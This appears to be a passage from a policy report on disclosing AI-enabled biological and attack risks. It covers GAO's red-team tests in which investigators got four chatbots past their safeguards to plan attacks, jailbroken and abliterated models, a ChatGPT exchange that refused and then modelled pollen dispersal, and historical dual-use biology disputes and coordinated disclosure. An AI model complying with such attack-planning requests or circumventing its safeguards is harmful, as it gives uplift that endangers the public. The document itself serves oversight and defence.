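MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO accepted three of the criticisms in Anthropic's written response: the tests captured one point in time, they included too few trials for statistical significance, and their results did not support comparisons between platforms.

The audit's four successes in four tests are compatible with a wide range of safeguard failure rates. If a determined tester succeeded only half the time, all four tests would still succeed one time in sixteen (0.5^4). The results do establish that the safeguards on each platform could fail, which is what GAO mainly wanted to know.

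Anthropic also pointed out that without a baseline the auditors had no measure of uplift. GAO conceded that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope, according to IBTimes UK. That answer is odd, because GAO had just told the public that AI reduced weeks or months of work to hours. Clearly labeling the figure as a guess would have been fairer.

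OpenAI mainly objected that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT contributed from what came from the investigators, their outside research and GAO's analysis. MeriTalk notes that the investigators drew on other sources and their own experience when they put the plans together. GAO referred OpenAI to its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. Both points can be true, but the public cannot determine how much ChatGPT contributed because GAO withheld the prompts, which could themselves have contained much of the plan.

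OpenAI reviewed 325 of the responses and concluded that three had broken its policies. It then gave the same requests to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which refused the requests that had produced those three and generally gave safer answers to the rest. OpenAI ran this test itself, and GAO's report includes no independent check of it. Walsh described a conversation about more than 300 prompts in which representatives of one company, probably OpenAI, said that a third of the answers were benign, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh said, before adding that the investigators had got what they wanted anyway.

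The three bad answers out of 325 could have been enough for a plan, or most of the plan could have come from answers that OpenAI considers acceptable individually. The second possibility is more worrying because stricter refusals of plainly dangerous questions would do little to prevent it. OpenAI could have helped readers by saying how much of the plan those three answers contained.

The other two companies gave weaker defences. Google said the tests used earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said the auditors had used paid accounts based in the United States, which it considers less risky than free or foreign ones. An attacker in the United States can also buy a subscription, so this does not seem much of an excuse. Both companies said they had improved their safeguards since the tests.

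One platform suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended, and two others later removed parts of the chat histories. The auditors could not tell whether these removals were a safety measure or an error. Either way, an attacker who had already copied the text would still have had it.

Withholding details also created a problem for the companies. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, thanked GAO for its care with sensitive material but asked for more detail so that the company could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. GAO could share its prompts with Anthropic without making them public.

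### Ways to show the risk without the recipe

Both reports relied mainly on redaction, and neither named the model behind all of its results. Other groups have published test scores, used harmless substitutes, compared a model that refuses with one that does not, or staged fictional disasters.

| Method | What it protects | What it costs in credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted text | The steps, names and targets | Readers cannot judge what is missing and must trust whoever saw the whole text |
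| Unnamed models | Information about which product will comply, and sometimes its maker's reputation | Nobody can check whether the maker has fixed the problem |
| Summary scores | The questions and correct answers | Readers may mistake a good exam result for practical ability |
| Harmless stand-in organisms or tasks | The details of the dangerous agent | Critics can reply that the example is harmless |
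| A refusing and a non-refusing model side by side | The answer, if the presenter shows only that the second model complied | The contrast shows that refusals matter, but not that the answer is any good |
| Scenario exercises | Any real attack method, if the scenario stays general | The writers decide how the story turns out |

Summary scores give a technical reader more usable information than the other methods do. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, for example, let critics check the size of the gains in biology without seeing the hazardous tasks. Few newspaper readers would check, and a single striking figure spreads more easily. Dance's article reports that ChatGPT outscored expert virologists but describes the exam only briefly.

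Developers can also report whether a model complies with dangerous requests without scoring the accuracy of its answers. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and publicly named them. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* summarises Anthropic's finding that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with requests to design biological weapons, among other things, "with little resistance". Anthropic had a competitor's motive to find fault, but its criticism is easier to believe because it also reported that another OpenAI model, o3, was better aligned with safety goals than its own models, and admitted that its test may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. The finding covers only compliance, and a model can comply with a request and still give a useless answer.

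Using a harmless stand-in in a demonstration creates a dilemma, as the balloon conversation shows. ChatGPT at first declined to model the spread of biological material, including seeds, pollen and spores, saying the information would be "too easy to repurpose for harm." It then modelled how pollen would drift over a large city in the western United States. Because pollen is harmless, OpenAI could answer that the example did not meaningfully help anyone. But if ChatGPT's warning was right, the calculation was dangerous because it would also work for a more harmful material.

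A stand-in that closely resembles the dangerous task makes a demonstration more convincing but risks giving away a method. CivAI's stand-in, advice on hiding an affair, was so distant from the dangerous task that it proved little. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues handled this better because participants had to do the stand-in tasks themselves, which tested whether the chatbot's advice was useful.

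Side-by-side comparisons are simple enough for any audience. NCITE gave reporters the results of one at the House session in April 2026. On 1 September, it returned to Congress with seven laptop stations for lawmakers, staff and other federal employees. Three congressional staffers got an unrestricted model to plan a terrorist attack, then asked whether they should carry it out, and the model said they should (NCITE, 2026). One of the three, who works for a member from Louisiana, called it "a real wake-up call."

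The chatbot's encouraging reply was probably the most memorable thing the staffers saw, but they could learn almost nothing from it about whether the plan would work. It is also safe to publish. Pedro Allende, the under secretary for science and technology, said that "seeing is believing" and that nothing could replace a member of Congress typing the question themselves. He may be right about what persuades politicians, but a specialist's grade for the plan would be better evidence of danger than the chatbot's reply.

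### NTI's fictional pandemic

The most thorough way to avoid giving out real instructions is to invent the attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, did this with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes how 14 senior people from government, industry and research discussed how to respond to a pandemic that begins in the imaginary country Ankovia. They included two people from Twist Bioscience, a company that sells made-to-order DNA, and the director of the German armed forces' microbiology institute.

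The story has three stages, and NTI used videos, including a fictional news report, to make it engaging. In the first, there are nearly 55,000 cases across 13 countries, and scientists notice signs of genetic engineering. In the second, four weeks later, investigators trace the virus to an extremist group called KILL-9, which had posed as a biotechnology start-up to buy synthetic DNA and equipment. In the third, a year after that, more than 850 million people have caught the disease and 60 million have died. The share of patients who die rises from 1.5 percent in the first stage to 7 percent in the last, which is consistent with the shortage of ventilators in the story.

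KILL-9 used biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data to predict or design things such as proteins. Severance and colleagues describe three types of tool in general terms, along with their medical uses, but do not explain how to combine them into a weapon. They do name the real virus that the fictional one descends from, and they say broadly what the engineering changed. So even this exercise reveals an idea, though a reader would be very far from being able to carry it out.

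An exercise can show the defences and benefits that a chatbot demonstration usually leaves out. Participants in NTI's exercise had to think about vaccines, hospitals and international investigations, and in the story AI helped to develop the vaccine. The attacker, KILL-9, also differs from the one in most chatbot demonstrations. It has money and trained virologists, so its success in the scenario is not evidence that AI can turn a novice into a weapon maker.

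The exercise's main weakness is that the pandemic happened because NTI scripted it. Deloitte, a consultancy, modelled how the disease spread, and the last stage gives a total of exactly 856,763,136 cases. That precision comes from the calculation and is not evidence of how likely such a pandemic is. The exercise's first finding is that the scenario is plausible and that technical and counter-terrorism experts find it deeply concerning. This judgement deserves some weight because well-qualified people made it, but the exercise could not test it. The same is true of the finding that AI is eroding the barriers to biological weapons.

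Exercises are better for finding gaps in a response than for proving that a threat exists. Severance and colleagues concluded that existing security arrangements were not equipped for AI-enabled biological threats and that countries lacked an official international forum to deal with them. Readers can check these claims against what governments have in place, whether or not they find KILL-9 plausible. A story in which AI helps with a biological attack will probably not persuade readers who already doubt that it could.

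### When readers can ask the chatbot themselves

When a newspaper leaves out a protocol, many of its readers can still ask a chatbot. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician on suspicion of plotting an attack for the Islamic State group, and accused him of trying to extract the toxin ricin. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and from AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information already available online. If the accusation is true, he did not need a leaked transcript, so redacting one would not have stopped him.

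Redaction still makes an attacker do some of the work. The journalists who tested the older version of Claude knew which microbe to ask about because Esvelt had found the problem first. Their readers don't know which one it was, and a novice who starts with a vague question may settle on an unpromising weapon. But this protection weakens as chatbots take more initiative. Relman said his chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask".

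Withholding the prompts, as GAO did, also forces an attacker to find another way past the safeguards. That may not take long, since the investigators used common techniques. An attacker with an abliterated model does not need a jailbreak at all. NCITE says that more than 5,000 of these models now exist, compared with none in 2023, and that people can download them for free and run them on their own computers, where nobody can trace the questions. It gives no figures for the accuracy of their answers, so it is hard to say how many would help someone plan a biological attack.

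A chatbot cannot easily provide an expert's assurance that a particular answer is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten of a chatbot's protocols would work, a novice cannot tell which, and each takes a month to try. The novice would need ten months on average to find one that works, but only one month with a published protocol that a specialist had approved. If nine in ten of the chatbot's protocols worked, the average would be only about five weeks, so publishing the approved one would save very little time.

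On these assumptions, redaction becomes less useful as chatbots make fewer mistakes. It matters most for material that experts have checked. GAO could safely tell the public that a bomb squad commander had approved a recipe because it withheld the recipe itself. Publishing both would have given an attacker a recipe known to have expert approval, which asking a chatbot would not. Similarly, publishing a biologist's corrections to a virus protocol could be more dangerous than publishing the chatbot's original answer.

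## What happened after earlier publications of dangerous biology?

Biologists argued over whether to publish dangerous results long before chatbots existed. After three disputes between 2002 and 2012, over poliovirus, botulinum toxin and bird flu, the scientists published their work in full. In two more recent cases, a test of companies that sell DNA and a warning about "mirror life", researchers consulted others before going public.

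### Poliovirus from a published sequence

In July 2002 a team led by Eckard Wimmer at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported making infectious poliovirus without a sample of the virus. The team used the virus's genetic sequence, which anyone could download, and about $100,000 worth of mail-order DNA. Mice infected with the new virus became paralysed. The Department of Defense had funded the research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Synthetic Poliovirus* (2002), a briefing for members of Congress.

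Specialists had expected the experiment to succeed. Scientists had produced poliovirus from a copy of its genome in 1981, though they had needed the virus itself to make the copy. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) write in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that the 2002 paper changed the policy debate because it removed the need for a live virus to start from.

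Wimmer defended the work as a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing". He said people had talked about the approach but had not taken it seriously. His critics replied that nearly every scientist already believed it would work, so there was no scientific need to try it. The genome scientist Craig Venter called it irresponsible to make a synthetic human pathogen. Others objected to publicising a recipe for a disease that health agencies had almost eliminated.

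If the critics were right that scientists already believed a virus could be synthesised, Wimmer's paper was close to being a demonstration, aimed at people who would not take the danger seriously until somebody had made one. It was far more conclusive than a chatbot transcript because the synthesised virus paralysed mice.

The editors of Science decided to publish the paper, and Donald Kennedy, the editor, argued that the public debate afterwards justified the decision. That is a weak defence, since almost any alarming paper will start a debate. The Congressional Research Service also noted that some people might think a more benign method could have started this one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 2.0* adds that Wimmer's team had consulted colleagues informally but had no outside review until it was time to publish. Science also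 left out a longer discussion of the implications, partly for lack of space, so readers got the result without much of the explanation that was supposed to make it a warning.

Most bioterrorism experts thought at the time that polio would make a poor weapon, because Americans were vaccinated and few infected people develop symptoms. Other viruses with small genomes were easier to get from nature than to synthesize. Smallpox was an exception, because the only acknowledged stocks were under guard in Russia and the United States. The Congressional Research Service estimated that making smallpox exactly as Wimmer had made polio would cost more than $2 million and take about 50 years, but warned that better technology could greatly reduce both figures. The estimate was probably reasonable in 2002, but in January 2018 Canadian scientists published their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox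 that experts had considered infeasible to make.

Representative Weldon introduced a resolution expressing "serious concern" about the paper's publication, but the House took no further action. Wimmer continued the research, and *Strain game* (Zimmer, 2011) reports that by 2011 he was making viruses that act like vaccines. Critics who saw the paper only as a stunt had underrated that possible benefit.

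Companies that sell DNA began to check their orders, but Wimmer's paper was not the only reason. At least one had agreed to test screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001, and the company that supplied Wimmer's DNA had suggested government oversight shortly before the paper came out. In June 2006, a reporter for The Guardian gave another demonstration by having a tiny piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. He had consulted scientists to make it as harmless as possible. That summer, seven companies formed a group to agree on common practices.

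The US government moved more slowly. It issued voluntary guidance on DNA synthesis screening in 2010 and expanded it in 2023. A rule requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen was due to take effect in April 2025, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May. Epstein and colleagues report that no replacement had appeared by June 2026, almost 24 years after Wimmer's warning.

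### Botulinum toxin in the milk supply

The next dispute was over a paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University, which modelled what would happen if a terrorist put botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, into the US milk supply. In their scenario, about 568,000 people received potentially lethal doses, according to *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005). The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences planned to publish the paper on 25 May 2005, but Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US health department, asked it not to. In a letter quoted in Progressive Grocer's *Despite NAS Concerns, Nation's Got Safe Milk, Says Industry*, he called the paper a "road map for terrorists".

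Wein was surprised, because he had tried to warn officials first. He told CBS News that he had discussed the work the previous autumn with the health department, the White House, the Department of Homeland Security and the dairy industry. A health department official then asked to see the paper. Wein sent it, heard nothing, and assumed there was no problem. He still thought the journal was right to delay publication and listen to the objections.

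The National Academy of Sciences, which publishes the journal, met officials and then published the paper on 28 June without substantive changes. Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, wrote in an accompanying editorial that such analysis could make the country safer. He and the researchers said much of the information was already on the internet. Wein added that publicity could put pressure on slow policymakers, and complained that neither the government nor the food industry had made any "perceptible move" to guard against deliberate contamination. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) put the cost of removing the threat at one cent per half-gallon of milk.

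The Stanford biophysicist Steven Block was one of the paper's defenders, although he had criticised Wimmer's poliovirus work in an article entitled "A Not-so-cheap Stunt". His two positions are compatible because dairies could cheaply fix the weakness that Wein and Liu had identified, but there was no fix for what Wimmer's experiment had shown to be possible.

The health department reasonably complained about who was making the decision. One of its spokesmen told the Los Angeles Times (*Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill*) that the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with any attack that followed. But the department had missed its best chance to object, which came when Wein sent it the paper. By the time the Academy decided, journalists had copies and Wein had described the scenario in The New York Times, so withholding the journal article would have protected only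 some of the details.

Other critics thought the paper was wrong about what terrorists could do. A critique on the website of the Federation of American Scientists called it a mathematical model built on "a thin supposition" about their abilities, not a road map. If the critique was right, the paper was both less dangerous than Simonson feared and less useful as a warning. Wein acknowledged that his figures for deaths and illness might be too high, because dairies had changed their pasteurisation since the attacks of September 2001.

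Neither side seems to have proposed a compromise. Wein's case for action depended on the size of the threat and the low cost of removing it, and he could probably have made that case just as well without the operational details.

Nobody has publicly linked an attack to the paper. Its effect on the dairy industry is hard to isolate, because the government was already trying to get every dairy to adopt the protective pasteurisation process when Alberts wrote his editorial. The clearest result was that the Academy recommended the paper as a case study for the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a new panel that advises the US government on research that others could misuse. The NSABB held its first meeting two days after publication.

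### Bird flu and the board that changed its mind

In 2005 government scientists recreated the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed more than 50 million people. This was NSABB's first case, and the board quickly supported publication without much public debate, according to *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014). The board's second case was the most serious publication dispute it has handled.

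The H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both groups. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in September 2011 and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The press had therefore spread the idea before the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) gave its advice, and the board could hope only to limit the spread of the details.

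In December 2011 NSABB unanimously recommended that Science and Nature publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Approved researchers would still have received the full details. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that the board thought the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. The board also worried, to a lesser degree, about accidents in laboratories that tried to copy the work. It could not enforce its recommendation, but both journals agreed in principle, on condition that the US government set up a system for sharing the withheld parts.

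The government had no such system, so nobody could carry out the compromise the board had recommended. Under a policy dating from 1985, the government treated basic research as either open or classified. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* argues that classification was also impractical, because the scientists had done the work in an unclassified setting.

The World Health Organization advised full publication in February 2012. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that Paul Keim, NSABB's chairman, was "disappointed" by advice to publish the papers. Keim did not oppose openness in general, and a decade earlier he had said that open access to anthrax genomes was essential to his method for telling strains apart in the investigation of the anthrax letters.

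At the end of March, NSABB reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. NIH explained that the board had seen new and clarified information in the manuscripts, unpublished data on the disease, and relevant security information, and had been persuaded that knowing the mutations could help scientists watch for dangerous strains in nature. These are good reasons to change one's mind, but the public could not check them because some of the evidence was unpublished or secret. The six dissenters had seen the same material and were not convinced.

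In April 2012, NIH accepted the new recommendation to publish the H5N1 studies. CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that the Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper. Both papers came out that year.

The dispute had more visible effects than the other two. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. On 29 March, the day NSABB met to reconsider, the White House issued a policy requiring extra review of federally funded work on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The policy revived a 2007 NSABB proposal that had gone unanswered for more than four years. In 2013 the health department added a stricter test for some H5N1 research. One of its conditions was that scientists could create a more transmissible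 virus only if it could also arise naturally.

The later policies seem to have flagged very little research for review. Epstein (2025) found in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the health department had reviewed only four proposals in the seven years after it adopted its 2017 rules on enhanced pandemic pathogens. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of those 63 misunderstood the definition or the policy missed most of the work, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring. The rules also covered only government-funded research.

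### Thirty-six of 38 DNA suppliers

In October 2023, Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT ran a test in which it ordered DNA fragments of the 1918 virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The fragments were enough to make the virus three times over, although the group did not need to make it. In Senate testimony, Esvelt (2024) said that the buyer had used a pseudonym, had no ties to influenza research, and had falsely claimed to work for another organisation, which did no laboratory work and had no reason to order DNA.

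Unlike most demonstrations, this test had a stated method and score. The FBI had approved it in advance, so no supplier or police force was likely to mistake it for a real plot. The public could learn the failure rate without learning how to build anything. In May 2024, Esvelt argued in an opinion article, *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, that companies should send hazardous sequences only to legitimate researchers whose work a biosafety authority has approved. The peer-reviewed paper followed in 2026.

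An industry consortium called the study misleading. Twelve of its members were among the companies that agreed to supply the DNA. The consortium said the suppliers knew that the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the customer and the sequences correctly. That is hard to reconcile with Esvelt's description of the buyer, unless the suppliers saw a link between the organisation and MIT. A second test, with a buyer with no respectable connections, would help settle this. The consortium's defence is not entirely reassuring, because an attacker could also claim to work for a reputable organisation.

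The researchers lightly disguised their orders, according to their conclusion as quoted by UNMC, the University of Nebraska's medical centre. The test therefore measured how suppliers handle a buyer who is trying to avoid detection, and they might have filled fewer undisguised orders. It did not show whether the buyer could have turned the fragments into a virus.

The test's influence on policy is uncertain. The White House published its screening rule four months after Esvelt's article, but President Biden had ordered work on it in October 2023, before the results were public. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the United States to screen orders and check customers. Researchers have had a more direct effect when they worked with suppliers. For example, a 2025 study of AI-designed proteins helped produce a software patch.

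The test also casts doubt on whether NSABB should have approved the 1918 work so easily. Esvelt told the Senate that the sequence published in 2005 had given his team "blueprints". The board could not have known how cheap and widely available synthetic DNA would become, and scientists had good reasons to study the deadliest influenza virus on record. But nobody could undo the board's decision when conditions changed.

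### Mirror life

In December 2024 a group of scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in known living things. Nobody has made one, but the scientists said they could not rule out that one would cause "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including humans. Esvelt (2025), in *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, quoted the passage to California legislators and listed mirror bacteria among the parts of his history that might bias him.

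Experts discussed the danger among themselves before describing it in Science and in an accompanying technical report. This gave sceptics a chance to find mistakes while the group could still decide not to publish. It also guarded against the unilateralist's curse, though with some risk that the experts would all make the same mistake.

The main argument for publishing was that research funders and laboratories could still decide not to make mirror bacteria, whereas Wimmer's critics learned of the danger only after he had made the virus. The argument against publishing was that the warning would give the idea to people who had never thought of it. The scientists could accept that risk more easily than someone publishing a working protocol, because no one could yet act on the idea. It is too early to tell whether the warning will succeed, and success would be hard to recognise because it would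 mean that nobody makes the bacteria.

### A vial at the United Nations

The scientists in these cases had a real result or a serious argument to present. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, held up a small vial of white powder at the United Nations Security Council while arguing that Iraq had biological weapons. The vial was a prop, and inspectors who searched Iraq after the invasion found no stockpile. Powell was right that a small amount of anthrax can cause panic, but the vial was not evidence that Iraq had any. The Council did not authorise the war, but many Americans found the speech convincing.

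### Judging the results of publication

Nobody has publicly traced an attack to the polio, milk or bird flu papers. This doesn't show that publishing them was safe, because biological attacks are so rare that a paper could double the risk without anyone noticing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a serious attack is 1 percent a year, and that a paper either has no effect on it or doubles it to 2 percent. The probability of twenty years without an attack is about 82 percent in the first case (0.99^20) and 67 percent in the second (0.98^20). Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should, after twenty such years, lower their estimate of the chance that the paper doubled the risk from 50 percent to about 45 percent.

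Even after an attack, investigators might not learn what the attacker had read. Al-Zawahiri's apparent remark about public warnings became known only because a journalist happened to buy the computer it was stored on. The absence of attacks may also have little to do with the papers, since terrorists had easier ways to obtain most of these agents. The benefits are just as hard to count, because nobody can identify an attack that a warning prevented.

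Policy changes are easier to see, but they are not always caused by the publication before them. The strongest case is bird flu, where a pause and two sets of rules followed within about 15 months of the first redaction advice, though the White House policy was based on advice from 2007. A later, broader funding pause in 2014 followed accidents with anthrax, smallpox and bird flu at government laboratories, not a publication. Alarming papers seem to help more in getting officials to act on existing proposals than in keeping the resulting rules in force.

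### Where the comparison with AI fails

Vogel, a researcher who interviewed Wimmer's team, found that one of the hardest parts of the poliovirus experiment depended on hands-on know-how. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* explains that the published protocols did not show this difficulty. A reader who failed at that point in 2002 would have had to find an expert, but today they could describe the failure to a chatbot and keep asking questions. The answers may be wrong, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that novices often fail anyway, but a chatbot, unlike a published paper, can respond to a reader's particular problem.

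A fixed text is also easier to review than a model. NSABB's members could read two manuscripts and vote on them, but no board can read everything a model might output. A journal can withhold a method from every reader by removing it from a paper. Redacting a transcript is less effective because readers can still ask the chatbot for the missing information, at least until the company changes the chatbot.

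Chatbots may also make older papers more dangerous. When CivAI got a chatbot to give instructions for recreating poliovirus, the model seemed to draw on a few public papers. In 2002 the editors of Science could assume that only skilled molecular biologists would be able to use Wimmer's article. A chatbot can now explain such articles to people without that training.

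## Who should be told first, and what may be published?

Computer security researchers had a routine for handling dangerous findings, called coordinated disclosure, long before AI raised concerns about biology. A person who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software, gives the company time to write a fix, and then publishes. There is often a deadline. For example, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency may publish a flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact the company, even if there is no fix (Millett, 2024, *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*).

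The deadline pressures the company to fix the flaw. If the finder promised to stay silent until a fix was ready, the company could put off the work while attackers looked for the same flaw. Customers also learn from the publication that they should install the fix, and other specialists can check that it works. People who follow this routine accept some danger if the deadline passes with no fix, because software companies can usually repair a flaw fairly quickly and send the repair to customers over the internet.

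### Why the routine fits biology badly

Suppose a group discovers that a chatbot gives novices correct instructions for making a dangerous virus. It tells the developer, which blocks the group's prompts and adds a filter for the subject. The model still contains the knowledge, so a jailbreak may still bring it out. Other companies have trained their models on much of the same scientific literature, so their chatbots may give the same help. The group would then have to warn all of them, including foreign companies and direct competitors, and each extra recipient increases the chance of a leak.

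Older versions of a chatbot are also a problem because they may still answer questions that the newest version refuses, as The New York Times' journalists found with Claude. With other outdated software, the customer who failed to update is usually the one who gets hacked. But an attacker can choose to use an outdated chatbot to harm other people, who have no say in which version is used.

If a company has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can keep using the model as it was released.

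Computer users can switch to a different operating system if theirs is vulnerable, but Millett points out that people who face a biological threat have no such option, and that some weaknesses in biological defences may be impossible to patch. He therefore doubts that a fixed deadline for publication suits such weaknesses. He still thinks finders should tell toolmakers, policymakers and biosecurity professionals, because disclosure can be partial.

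*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024), a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that defenders will have time to respond only if attackers either do not know about a capability or cannot get access to an AI system that has it. A public demonstration of what a freely downloadable model can do removes both protections, because attackers learn about the capability and can already get the model. A closed briefing keeps attackers ignorant only as long as the guests and organisers say nothing, and they talked about all five of the Washington demonstrations.

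Before deciding whom to tell, a group should work out whether it has found a particular jailbreak or a general ability. The model's developer can block a particular jailbreak, so the usual practice for software flaws works reasonably well: the group tells the developer privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Nobody can patch a general ability to explain virology, but DNA suppliers and health agencies can prepare for its misuse if they hear about it early.

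### When a deadline helps

Whether to set a deadline depends largely on whether publicity would speed up the repair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monthly chance of serious misuse is 1 percent while a flaw is secret and 3 percent once it is public, and that the company needs ten months to fix it. If the finder waits for the fix, the chance of misuse before the repair is about 10 percent (1 − 0.99^10). If the finder publishes after a month and a half and the company keeps the same pace, the chance rises to about 24 percent. But if publicity makes the company finish the repair within three months of the original report, the chance is about 6 percent.

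If nobody can fix a weakness, the higher monthly risk would continue indefinitely, and the deadline would bring no benefit unless publicity led to some other defence. The calculation also assumes that the finder can tell whether a company is slow or has a hard problem, which is difficult from outside.

### How a Microsoft team closed a gap in DNA screening

The best example of coordinated disclosure in biology began in autumn 2023 with Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. He was worried about AI protein-design tools, many of which are free for anyone to download. DNA suppliers screen orders largely by comparing them with known dangerous sequences. Horvitz wondered whether a design tool could change a toxin's sequence enough to pass screening while leaving the toxin harmful. He and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his team, tested this on computers with altered versions of ricin,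 without making any toxin. Horvitz's page on *The Paraphrase Project* dates their first technical report to 27 October 2023.

They took the problem to two suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they dealt directly with the companies' chief executives, chief scientists and other leaders. The altered sequences passed through the existing filters. Horvitz and Wittmann then assembled a confidential team from several organisations to look for a solution. It included Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software. Horvitz also consulted Microsoft's head of security, and the team borrowed a protocol from computer emergency response teams, which organise the response to newly found software flaws.

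Beal asked the others, "Who can we safely tell?" They decided that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. Telling such a person adds little danger, since they could find the flaw on their own. But someone could meet this standard without being trustworthy or having any use for the information. Most of the people who joined could help with the repair, which is a better reason for telling them.

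Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that the work took 10 months and ended with a patch that the team distributed to DNA synthesis companies around the world. Under a 45-day deadline, the team could have published more than eight months before the patch was ready. *Science* published the peer-reviewed paper on 2 October 2025, nearly two years after the first technical report.

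Before the repair, some screening tools could not reliably detect the altered sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper, that the repaired tools caught an average of 97 percent of the sequences most likely to work like the natural protein. Some tools may have caught fewer, and the team used computer predictions to judge which altered proteins were likely to work. A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins to check the danger, suggested that the design tools might not be good enough to make a protein that both works and gets past the updated screening.

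The team withheld the hazardous data from the public, but other scientists, including sceptics, can apply for access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a private organisation in Geneva, holds the data and handles requests. NSABB had wanted this kind of tiered access for the bird flu papers, but the US government had no system to provide it. IBBIS is not wholly independent of the team, since one of its staff co-wrote the paper.

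### How long the repair may last

The same team has since given the patched software a harder test. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler et al., July 2026) reports that two of the four tools did well without further changes, one missed too many dangerous sequences, and one raised too many false alarms. Newer versions of those last two performed better. IBBIS again controls access to the data.

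Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. Software that looks for resemblance would miss a working toxin that barely resembled any natural one, though they think current tools are largely incapable of designing one. The planned alternative is software that predicts what a sequence does, but nobody has a version ready to use. The patch is therefore a temporary fix, and the work has to continue, as it does for antivirus software.

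### Why the case may be hard to repeat

The team could not recall the protein design tools because people already had copies, so it fixed the problem at a later stage, where a digital design becomes physical DNA. Someone who finds that a downloadable chatbot gives dangerous advice could similarly warn DNA suppliers as well as the chatbot's developer. Warning suppliers would not help with a biological agent that an attacker can get without ordering DNA.

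It also helped the team that only a small number of companies made the screening software, that they were willing to cooperate, and that a repair turned out to be possible. Horvitz could also get a chief executive to take his call. A small non-profit like CivAI might reach only customer service, although it could ask a better connected organisation to pass on the warning.

The companies also had a commercial interest in a successful repair, and several of their employees co-wrote the paper. Only the companies could have updated the software, but their stake in the result is a good reason to have outsiders test it. The IBBIS arrangement gives outsiders a way to do so.

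### A central office for warnings

O'Brien and colleagues want to make this kind of response routine. They interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and other organisations, and proposed a system with three roles. A "finder" discovers that an AI system has a dangerous capability and reports it to the developer and to a "coordinator", preferably a government office. The coordinator decides which reports are serious and passes those to "defenders", such as health agencies, AI companies and DNA suppliers. The public hears later, so that defenders have as much time as possible.

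The main advantage for a finder is having one office to tell. An outsider who finds a problem in one chatbot has no easy way to learn whether it affects others, but a coordinator could arrange for other developers to check. The system would also help finders who don't know which agency is responsible, or whose reports a company has ignored. O'Brien and colleagues ask developers to publish a policy for outside researchers and set up a way to receive their reports.

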